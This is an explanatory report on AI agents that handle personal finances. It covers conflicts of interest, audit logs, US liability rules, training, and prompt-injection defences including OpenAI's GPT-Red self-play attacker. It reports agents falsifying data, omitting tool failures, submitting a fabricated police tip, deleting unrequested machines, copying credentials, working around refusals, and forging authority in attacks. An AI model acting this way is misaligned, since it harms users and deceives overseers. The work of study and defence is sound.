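Ana's father, Luis, is 81. Her brother Marco set up an agent for him and gives it most of its instructions. Marco tells the agent to send him $3,000 from Luis's account "for expenses" and not to mention this to Luis.

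The agent should act for the person whose money it is. If Luis can make his own decisions, Marco has only the authority Luis has given him, and the agent should ask Luis about the $3,000. If Luis no longer can, Marco may hold a power of attorney, a document that lets him manage his father's money. Marco must then use that money for Luis, and normally can't give any of it to himself unless the document allows it.

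The $3,000 may reimburse Marco for his father's medicine, so the agent should ask for receipts before it suspects theft. It should refuse to hide the payment from Luis whatever the receipts show. A provider that lets relatives run an agent should also require a trusted contact other than the relative in charge, so that the agent can report concerns about that relative to someone else.

### Commissions and advertising

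Deception could also come from the agent's provider, which may profit from a bad choice. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, tells bank executives that the AI companies' agents do not work for the consumer, because they collect the data that used to belong to the banking relationship. Hedges is equally wary of agents that banks might build to sell more products and earn more fees.

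Suppose Ana asks for a better savings account. One bank pays 4.0% interest. Another pays 3.6%, but gives the agent's provider $75 for each new customer. On $9,000, the second account would earn her $36 less a year. If the agent recommends it, she will probably approve, because it pays more than her current account and she never sees the 4.0% option.

The provider's financial interests could also distort the agent's response to scams. A provider that earns a fee on each payment loses income whenever its agent delays one. Having to refund victims would give the provider a reason to catch more scams, as it did for British banks, but also to block legitimate payments. A provider that bears no losses might add warnings mainly to protect itself. A parliamentary group in Britain has asked the regulator to make sure banks don't use warnings as grounds to refuse refunds, according to Regulation Tomorrow's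 *APPG on Fair Banking publishes report on APP fraud* (2025).

### The case for a fiduciary duty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. US investment advisers owe their clients this duty. The law imposes it where one person has power over another's affairs and the other can't easily check the work. The relationship between a personal agent and its user fits that description well. The duty would fall on the agent's provider.

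The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders. That objection is strong against a business funded by advertising, but weaker against a provider whose users pay a subscription, since it could give up commissions and still make money.

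A duty to act in Ana's "best interests" could also make agents more controlling. A provider worried about lawsuits might have its agent refuse to buy the shares in the small company. A duty of loyalty avoids this because it prohibits the provider from profiting at Ana's expense but does not require the agent to judge what is good for her.

The agent should rank options as if the provider earned nothing from any of them. If the provider does earn money from an option, the approval screen should state the amount and the best alternative: "We receive $75 if you open this account. Another bank would pay you $36 more a year." Disclosure alone is a weak protection, because people click past it as they do past other warnings. Providers should take no commissions on savings, loans and investments, where a poor choice can cost the user money for years.

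## Audit trails and correcting mistakes

Suppose Ana notices in January that $1,840 left her account in December, and she can't remember why. She needs an audit trail, a record that software makes as events happen and that other people can use to establish what her agent did and on whose authority. Asking the agent isn't enough, because it may be wrong about its own work, and its provider may have replaced the model since December.

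### What the record must establish

An audit trail should answer six questions about every consequential action:

- Who asked for it?
- Under what authority did the agent act?
- What information did the agent rely on?
- What did the user see and approve?
- What did the program actually do?
- What was the result?

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives a similar list for markets where software agents pay each other, one that includes whether the seller delivered the service. A bank's confirmation shows only that the money arrived, so if Ana later finds a cracked tile, the record should also include her complaint.

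A chat history is not enough to answer most of these questions. It contains what Ana and the agent wrote to each other, but usually not the approval screen, the bank's reply or the emails the agent read in the background. The agent's summary is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may leave something out. The program around the model should therefore write the audit trail, and the model should be unable to edit it.

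US law took a similar approach to electronic banking in the 1970s. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that lawmakers required receipts because disputes would otherwise come down to the customer's word against the bank's.

### The log of Ana's payment

Suppose Ana approved Harbor Tile's original invoice on December 2. The log might look like this:

| No. | Time | Entry | Source |
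|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | Task T-58 starts under "Handle my bills", a standing permission Ana gave on October 1 | Permission records |
| 2 | 09:02:14 | Agent reads email M-2207: invoice 212, $1,840, account ending 4471 | Email tool |
| 3 | 09:02:20 | Agent reads the quote Ana accepted on November 3; total and account number match | Document tool |
| 4 | 09:02:21 | No earlier payment to this account, so rule 6 (version 12) requires approval | Payment rules |
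| 5 | 09:03:05 | Ana's phone displays approval screen A-91; exact copy saved | Approval program |
| 6 | 09:06:48 | Ana approves A-91 with her fingerprint | Ana's phone |
| 7 | 09:06:50 | Program sends one order: $1,840.00 to the account ending 4471 | Payment program |
| 8 | 09:06:57 | Bank reports the transfer complete, reference ending 7730 | Bank |
| 9 | 09:07:02 | Agent writes: "I paid Harbor Tile for the bathroom." | Model's own words |

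The program saves an exact copy of the screen because a record that Ana approved is of little use unless others can see what she approved. Goodwin advises payment firms that the record has to establish what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions, and that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The log also records the version of the payment rules, since the provider may have changed them by January. Refused and failed attempts need entries too, because without them nobody could tell whether the agent had tried to get round a limit.

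### How hash chaining exposes changes

The provider keeps this log, and it might want to change an entry that shows its own mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that ties an AP2 mandate to one basket, which a hash function, H, calculates from the text. The program makes one for each entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Each fingerprint thus depends on the current entry and on the previous fingerprint, which in turn depends on everything before it.

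Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 7 from $1,840 to $1,480. The stored h(7) no longer matches the entry. If the employee replaces h(7), h(8) will be wrong, and correcting h(8) will make h(9) wrong. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all three and leave no trace. To prevent this, the program has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the provider can't alter it, such as Ana's phone or an independent service. If her phone holds the original h(9), it won't match the h(9) in the rewritten chain.

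The chain can't reveal events that the program never logged or detect entries that were false when logged. An employee could also delete the newest entries if no outside copy covers them yet.

Comparing the log with other people's records helps find missing entries. If Ana's bank statement shows a payment that isn't in the log, something went wrong. This works well for payments because the bank keeps its own records, but often nobody else records that the agent opened her tax folder. The program should therefore write a log entry before each tool call and block the call if it can't write one.

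### Keeping the log from becoming a second tax folder

The agent's log should refer to sensitive data without copying it. An entry could read "used the saved password for the electricity company", but should never include the password itself. If a log copied everything the agent read, leaking it would be almost as dangerous as leaking Ana's inbox. The log should identify her Social Security number by a random label that means nothing outside her own records. A hash would not protect the number, because there are at most a billion nine-digit numbers and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match.

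Ana should be able to read the whole log. The provider's staff should see only the entries they need to investigate a specific problem, and the program should log each time they look. The agent shouldn't have unrestricted access either, because searching old entries would bring data from finished tasks back into the model's context.

The provider also has to delete old data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. To avoid this, it can store the details separately, combine them with a long random value, and put only a hash of the result in the chain. After the provider deletes the details and the random value, the chain can still be verified, and nobody can recover the details from the hash.

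How long the agent should keep details depends on what they might be needed to prove. It could delete copies of emails after about four months, when the main deadlines for disputing a payment have normally passed. It should keep payment entries for at least two years, the period for which US banks must keep evidence that they followed the rules on electronic transfers. It should keep entries about a tax return for at least three years, because the IRS normally has that long to demand more tax. While a dispute is open, the agent should not delete any related records.

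### Linking records across companies

Even a perfect log kept by the agent's provider covers only the provider's part of a purchase. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (republished by Fortune in August), Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

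Luitel proposes a task reference, a random identifier for one job that appears in every company's records. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider turns the request into limits that other companies' software can check: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user approves this version.
2. The provider signs a record that ties the user's account, the agent and these limits to the task reference.
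3. The agent includes the reference in each request, and every company stores it.
4. At checkout, the shop compares the purchase with the signed limits and blocks it.
5. The user receives a receipt in plain language, which says that the agent attempted a checkout and why it failed.

The reference gives the agent no authority by itself. It contains no name or account number, but companies could still use it to link a person's activities, so Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. Those companies would still need to keep it in their old records, or it would be useless in a dispute.

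The proposal would settle the shirt case, because a shop's software can easily check "buy nothing". It would help less with the $85 phone charge on Ana's internet bill, since the shop can't judge a purpose. It also relies on shops to turn away sales, which they have little reason to do unless they bear the loss. Signed mandates under Google's AP2 already carry some of this evidence, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records.

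A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents like Ana's to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards, but the institute plans to start with agents that work inside organisations. In the meantime, Ana's agent could put its task number in the reference field of her transfer, so that she could use her bank's record to find the right part of the agent's log.

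### Why the agent's own report is not enough

In September 2026, OpenAI published a test of whether models report that something has gone wrong. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. When the testers gave Astra time budgets, as dots have, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%. The test left out the standard instructions that discourage such omissions in OpenAI's products, so users may see fewer of them.

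Astra is clearly much better, although an earlier version of the test showed only about a tenfold gap between the two models. Even a 3% rate matters, because it applies when a tool has failed and Ana most needs to be told about it. If her agent couldn't open the IRS website and still wrote "You don't owe anything", she might miss a deadline.

Asking the agent again doesn't always correct a mistake. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. The program running the agent can record a failed search without relying on the model's honesty, and it should display "search unavailable" next to the agent's answer.

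### The police tip that nobody noticed

Someone also has to read the record. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting it had made up.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police found it marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached a detective, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

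Anthropic noticed the tip 72 days after the agent submitted it, and the call to the police came nine days later. The website had a record of the tip throughout, and Anthropic evidently did too, since it could later quote the message. Anthropic had prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but ABC News reports that its instructions did not rule out filling in an ordinary form. Rules can easily miss a case like this, so someone has to check what the agent did as well as what it was told. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

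Nobody can read every entry in Ana's log, and she would not want the provider's staff reading through it. Software can compare the log with her bank statement every day and flag unusual events, such as the agent's first message to a government office. Ana should get a short weekly list of payments and disclosures, with anything unusual at the top.

### What the agent should do after an error

Suppose a software fault lets Ana's agent pay a false $400 invoice from a roofing company without asking her. An hour later, the agent finds that she never hired a roofer.

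The agent stops making payments to new payees, because the same fault could let another unapproved payment through. It can still pay the user's rent. It should not try to repair the damage by itself, for example by moving money out of her savings to cover the gap, since that would be a second action she hadn't approved.

If the agent has paid an invoice that it now thinks is false, it should tell the user plainly. It could write, "I sent $400 to a roofing company this morning without asking you. I can't find any sign that you hired it, and I think the invoice is false. Please call your bank now, on the number on your card." The message should not begin with good news about the user's other bills or call the payment "an issue with a transaction".

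**The agent contains the damage.** It may give up its own access without permission, but Ana decides whether to restrict hers. She can ask the bank to try to recall the transfer. If the agent leaked data instead, it should tell her exactly what it sent and to whom, so that she can freeze her credit files or warn Ben if the data is his. If it made a false statement, it should help her correct the statement with whoever received it, as Anthropic eventually did with the police.

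To preserve the record, the agent leaves the false invoice in her inbox, and the program saves a full copy and suspends deletion. Any correction to the log is added as a new entry, and old entries stay unchanged.

**The agent helps Ana dispute the payment in time.** It can collect the evidence and draft the claim, but the claim has to be true. If Ana approved a payment and later regretted it, the agent must not call it unauthorised. Goodwin expects some shoppers to present a change of mind as goods "not delivered as agreed", and an agent could make such false claims far too easy.

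### US deadlines and limits

Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The longer a customer waits to report an unauthorised transfer, the more she can lose. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits:

| What happened | When Ana tells the bank | The most she can lose |
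|---|---|---|
| Someone used her lost or stolen card or code | Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| Same | Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first such transfer | $500 |
| Same | After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus all transfers after the 60 days until she tells the bank |
| Someone took money without using a card or code | Within 60 days after that statement | Nothing |
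| Same | After those 60 days | All transfers after the 60 days until she tells the bank |

For the higher amounts, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. In one of Benton's examples, a thief takes $100 and $600 with a stolen debit card in January and another $400 in April. The customer knows about the theft from the start but reports it only after the 60 days have passed, so she bears $900 of the $1,100.

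A bank can't increase a user's liability for a theft because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. It must also allow her extra time to report the theft if she was in hospital or on a long trip. Someone acting for her can give notice, although the bank may ask for proof, so an agent could in principle report a theft while she is on a flight.

The police tip shows how easily someone who is slow to check records could miss the deadline. If the July 18 event had been a theft from a bank account, and the bank had sent the statement on July 31, the 60-day deadline would have been September 29. Anthropic noticed the tip one day before that date and reported it eight days after.

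Once Ana reports an error, her bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. These rules don't cover wires. Goodwin explains that a customer is generally bound by a wire she never authorised if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that she had agreed to.

Regulation Z caps the user's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50. It also lets her dispute billing errors, including charges for goods she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. By law, she must write to the card issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement with the charge, though card networks often allow about 120 days. The agent should include the earliest deadline in its first message to her about the charge.

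### Does giving an agent access make its errors "authorised"?

These limits help Ana only if the $400 payment counts as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, that means someone other than the consumer started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer received no benefit. But the rule makes an exception for anyone she gave her "access device", which the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines as a card, code or "other means of access" to her account. If that person does more than she allowed, she generally bears the loss from transfers made before she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

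Lawyers disagree about how this applies to AI agents. Goodwin considers it "largely settled" that, between customer and bank, a customer who hands over credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they could owe dramatically more under Regulation E because of agents. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats responsibility as an open question and adds that the bank must prove a transfer was authorised.

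If Ana gave the agent her password, Goodwin has the better argument whether the law treats the agent as her tool or like a person. If the agent is her tool, she made the payment herself, and if it is like a person, she gave that person her access device.

Her case is stronger if the bank issued a token limited to $90 a month for the internet company and then let a $400 payment through, because the bank had agreed to that limit and could have enforced it. A prompt injection is the hardest case. The exception does not protect the bank if a thief obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, but here the thief deceives the agent that has the device and never obtains it himself. The rule was not written with that situation in mind.

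Credit cards raise the same problem, because a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear, at best, whether letting an agent make purchases gives it that authority. Ana can still dispute goods that are not what the shop agreed to deliver, and Goodwin notes that in practice the shop bears that loss. Until courts or regulators decide, she should assume that she will have to pay for her agent's mistakes with bank transfers. If she stops using the agent, she should tell the bank as well as the provider.

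She might instead claim the $400 from the provider. Goodwin thinks such disputes will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. But few people will sue over $400. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many small claims would succeed, partly because online services often use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Some terms, such as Robinhood's, also make the customer responsible for the agent's losses.

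Providers should therefore promise to refund any payment that the log shows the user did not permit. This would give them a reason to prevent errors, much as the British refund rules did for banks. They would also have a reason to alter the log, so Ana's phone should hold the log's latest fingerprint before anything goes wrong.

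## Training an agent to follow the rules

Software outside the model can block a $1,840 transfer to a new payee, but it can't recognise that a phone Ana never ordered has nothing to do with her internet bill. The model has to make that judgement and decide when to ask her instead, and providers train it to do both.

### From a written rule to behaviour

Suppose a provider wants its agent to follow the rule "Ask the user before paying an account she has never paid." A language model can explain this rule perfectly well and still break it. Developers typically try to close that gap in four steps:

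1. People write the rule precisely enough that two reviewers would agree on whether the agent followed it. "Be careful with payments" fails this test.
2. The model learns from worked examples. Each one contains a situation, such as an invoice from a new tiler, and a good response, and training makes that response more likely. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model practises on invented inboxes and bank accounts. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
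4. Attackers try to make the model break the rule, and the model trains on their attacks. This is adversarial training.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning needs a complete demonstration for every case, while reinforcement learning needs only the situation and a way to reward proper behaviour. Developers can therefore train an agent on a million invoices without writing the right answer to each one.

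OpenAI published one version of this process in 2024, called deliberative alignment. A model writes example answers with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a second model discards the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on the answers, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice, and also on harder problems, such as what common sense means for an agent.

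In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, the model produces more of its own training material. It drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and is then trained on the new version. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices determine the reward. Anthropic developed this method for harmful questions in a chat, where a grader can judge an answer by reading it. Judging a payment is harder because the grader also has to know what Ana permitted.

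### Rules in training and rules at run time

A provider can also include the rules in the text the model receives every time it runs. OpenAI, for example, puts its confirmation policy in the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to follow two policies when they operate a computer: this one, which developers can change, and OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions.

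OpenAI uses run-time rules partly because it can update them quickly when it finds a problem, without retraining the model. The rules also let developers choose their own thresholds. A company might let its agent order $200 of office supplies without asking, while Ana would want to be asked about a $90 payment to a stranger.

An agent with a written policy still needs training, because the policy works only if the model has learned to obey it, even 50 steps into a task or when a web page contradicts it. A developer might also forget to supply a policy, and the agent would then have only its trained habits.

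Moving a rule from the prompt into training can make an agent less likely to follow it. OpenAI used to give its models extra-cautious instructions to prevent them from overwriting a user's files. For GPT-5.6, it trained this caution into the models instead, to let them work more independently. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the score for finishing the task without an overwrite stayed at 0.44. The models differ in other ways too, so the change may not explain the whole drop. But for payments, more independence would not justify a similar drop, so providers should keep the written policy there even if a model seems to manage without it.

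### Asking too much and too little

In training, the provider has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. Suppose a needless question costs the agent 1 point, a payment without the required approval costs λ points, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the chance that the payment needs approval. (In the earlier formula, p was the chance that the payment was wrong.)

If the agent pays without asking, its expected penalty is p × λ. If it asks, the question is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is 1 − p. It should therefore ask when

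p × λ > 1 − p, which means when p > 1 / (1 + λ).

At λ = 19, the agent should ask when the chance is above 5%. Suppose Ana's electricity bill arrives under a slightly different company name, and the agent puts the chance that this is a new payee at 3%. Paying has an expected penalty of 0.57 and asking has one of 0.97, so the agent pays. At 8%, the expected penalty is 1.52 for paying and 0.92 for asking, so the agent asks.

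The earlier example gives a rough value for λ. Asking about Harbor Tile's invoice was worth $11.04 and cost $0.50, a net gain of $10.54, or about 21 times the cost of an interruption, so λ = 19 is about right for that payment. For a $9,000 transfer with the same chances of error, λ would be about 107, and the agent should ask when p is above 0.9%. If a provider uses one penalty for every payment, its agent will ask too often about small bills or too rarely about transfers of savings.

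Training can easily produce an agent that always asks or never asks by accident. If the graders penalise only unapproved payments, the agent can avoid every penalty by always asking. If they reward only finished tasks, λ is effectively zero and the agent scores best by never asking. OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 measures whether a monitor can detect from a model's reasoning that it is asking for permission just to avoid a task.

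The right penalty doesn't help if the agent misjudges p. The agent learns how often approval is necessary partly from its practice cases, so if half of those involve thieves, it may ask too many questions about Ana's ordinary mail.

### What graders can misjudge

A grader that reads only the agent's final message can't tell whether the agent followed the rules. It would give full marks to "I checked with Ana first" whether or not the agent asked her. A grader for payments should instead read the tool calls and the approval record.

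A record that the agent asked for permission does not show that the user gave it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI reports that the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A grader that gave credit for asking would have rewarded this behaviour, so it should give credit only if the user approved the action before the agent took it.

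Prompt injections are hard to grade because attackers want many different things. One might want Ana's money, and another might only want her agent to reply in a different language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper on automated attackers, concluded that no single grader covers this range. GPT-Red's training uses rewards specific to each scenario, but graders still make mistakes. When OpenAI replayed a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader counted one successful attack, but a person who checked it found that it had failed. Such an error matters more in training, where the model learns from it, than in a test, where it barely changes the score.

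Models may also learn to reason about how they will be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming." OpenAI saw slightly more of it as Astra's training went on. If an agent asks Ana only because it suspects a test, it might not ask when real money is at stake.

### Training on fixed attacks

Several groups have published ways to train models to resist prompt injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Berkeley and Meta published one such method, SecAlign, in 2024. Each training example contains an injected instruction and two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection, and the model learns to prefer the first. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time after this training.

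Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks its automated attackers had found, and reported in 2025 that the model resisted them better without losing much ability on normal tasks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them, even if they sound urgent or official. In November 2025, it reported that an attacker with 100 attempts at each browser scenario succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards on, which it said was still a meaningful risk.

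A low success rate may only mean that the attacks were too easy, as AgentDojo had already shown. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including a later version of SecAlign, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Wallace and colleagues, including Nasr, explain that collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

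### GPT-Red: an attacker that learns too

OpenAI's answer was to train the attacker as well. GPT-Red is a model that learns to write prompt injections by self-play, which means that it and the models it attacks train against each other. If Ana's agent were the defender, a round would go roughly like this:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as sorting out her bills, and a place where an outsider could insert text, such as the body of one email.
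2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it.
4. Software and other models check that the final attack changes only what a real outsider could change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
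6. Both models learn from their rewards, and the next round begins.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to read email. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company also tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and found its normal abilities unaffected.

GPT-Red tended to settle on one kind of attack when it trained against a single defender, but with many defenders it had to find the weakness of each. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it forged text that looked like the defender's own reasoning, complete with an invented policy, and the defender acted on this reasoning as if it were its own. These forgeries worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's sample attacks include fraudulent payment instructions and attempts to disable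 two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

In a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. An email saying that Ana has already agreed to a payment uses the same kind of false authority.

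OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and extended the approach for Astra. This helps explain why, as described earlier, resistance to OpenAI's own attacks through third-party content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

This is a large improvement, but the test comes from the same GPT-Red programme as the training, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The Gray Swan results given earlier also suggest this. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on especially strong attacks and types of task that they had kept out of its training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat. Ana's false invoices would come through her email, so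 they belong to the group that succeeded more often. OpenAI, which had earlier trained a similar attacker against its browser agent, called prompt injection an open challenge that it expected to work on for years.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. To measure this, OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. It made the tests deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and easily confused files, but every task had a safe solution.

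The table shows how often each model caused harm the user did not intend. Each cell gives the rate without a confirmation policy, followed by the rate with one. The policy is on by default for users.

| Outcome (% of tests) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
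| Data exfiltration | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Security weakening | 7.3 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

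In payment tests, better training and a written policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about the same amount. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra, the better-trained model, made them in 6.8% of tests without the policy and 4.3% with it.

With the policy, however, Astra was barely better on transactions than Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation, which had a rate of 4.6%. In normal use, Astra improves on Terra mostly by sending fewer unauthorised messages.

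The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, the sending of data to places where it shouldn't go. The rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be because a confirmation policy names actions, such as purchases, at which the agent must pause. An agent can recognise a purchase, but it may not notice that a file it is sharing for a good reason also contains someone's salary. A separate check on the data the agent sends, like the one Wang and Zhang tested, is better suited to this problem.

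OpenAI designed the tests to cause mistakes, so 4.3% is not the share of Ana's payments that would go wrong. The figures are more useful for comparing models and safeguards. They date from September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has since covered a newer version of Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal computer-use benchmark. OpenAI wrote the benchmark and ran it on Astra during training, so the comparison may favour Astra.

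### Does persistence make agents exceed their authority?

Developers want agents that keep trying when something fails, which may be why some go too far. OpenAI found that in its employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though rarely. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it searched hidden files for login tokens and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running.

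OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. The effect can also be stronger when the instructions emphasise persistence, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits the cost model. If a grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, training rewards an agent that gets around a restriction over one that stops at it.

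But Astra's results suggest that an agent can be persistent without overstepping its limits. In a test where the model ran into a warning or a refused request, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an off-limits shortcut. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra still kept working and solved 1.3% of the problems properly. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they came up in Astra's other training tasks. It seems an agent can learn to keep trying within its limits if the graders check how it succeeded.

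OpenAI's second cause is that models sometimes assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. The UK institute's results fit this well. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions for its simulated challenges didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A purely persistent agent would have had just as much reason to attack in both versions. Clear limits therefore help, but Ana can't list everything her agent may not do, so training has to teach it not to assume an action is allowed just because her instructions don't mention it.

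Astra hasn't fully learned this. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, it received 34 flags for serious overreach, compared with 73 for Sol, but it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. If Ana asked for an hourly check on her bills, the same mistake could let the helper act without her approval, which is the protection she relies on most.

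All of this evidence comes from coding, office work and cybersecurity, so it may not apply exactly to household payments. An improvement in one version may also be lost in the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that in internal tests the new model had acted without users' permission and had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Providers therefore need to test each new version before it manages users' bills, even if the previous one behaved well.

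## Testing whether an agent follows the rules

To find out whether a new version of Ana's agent would pay a false invoice, its provider has to give it the chance to pay one. The safe way to do this is with a simulated bank and an inbox of invented email. The agent has the same tools as in the real product, but no real money moves.

### Building a sound test

The most informative test cases come in pairs that differ in a single fact. Suppose the agent has permission to pay Ana's usual electricity bill without asking. In one case, a $60 bill arrives with the company's usual account number. In the other, the same bill arrives with a different account number. The agent should pay the first bill and ask Ana about the second. If it pays both, it has missed the change. If it asks about both, it may be asking about every bill.

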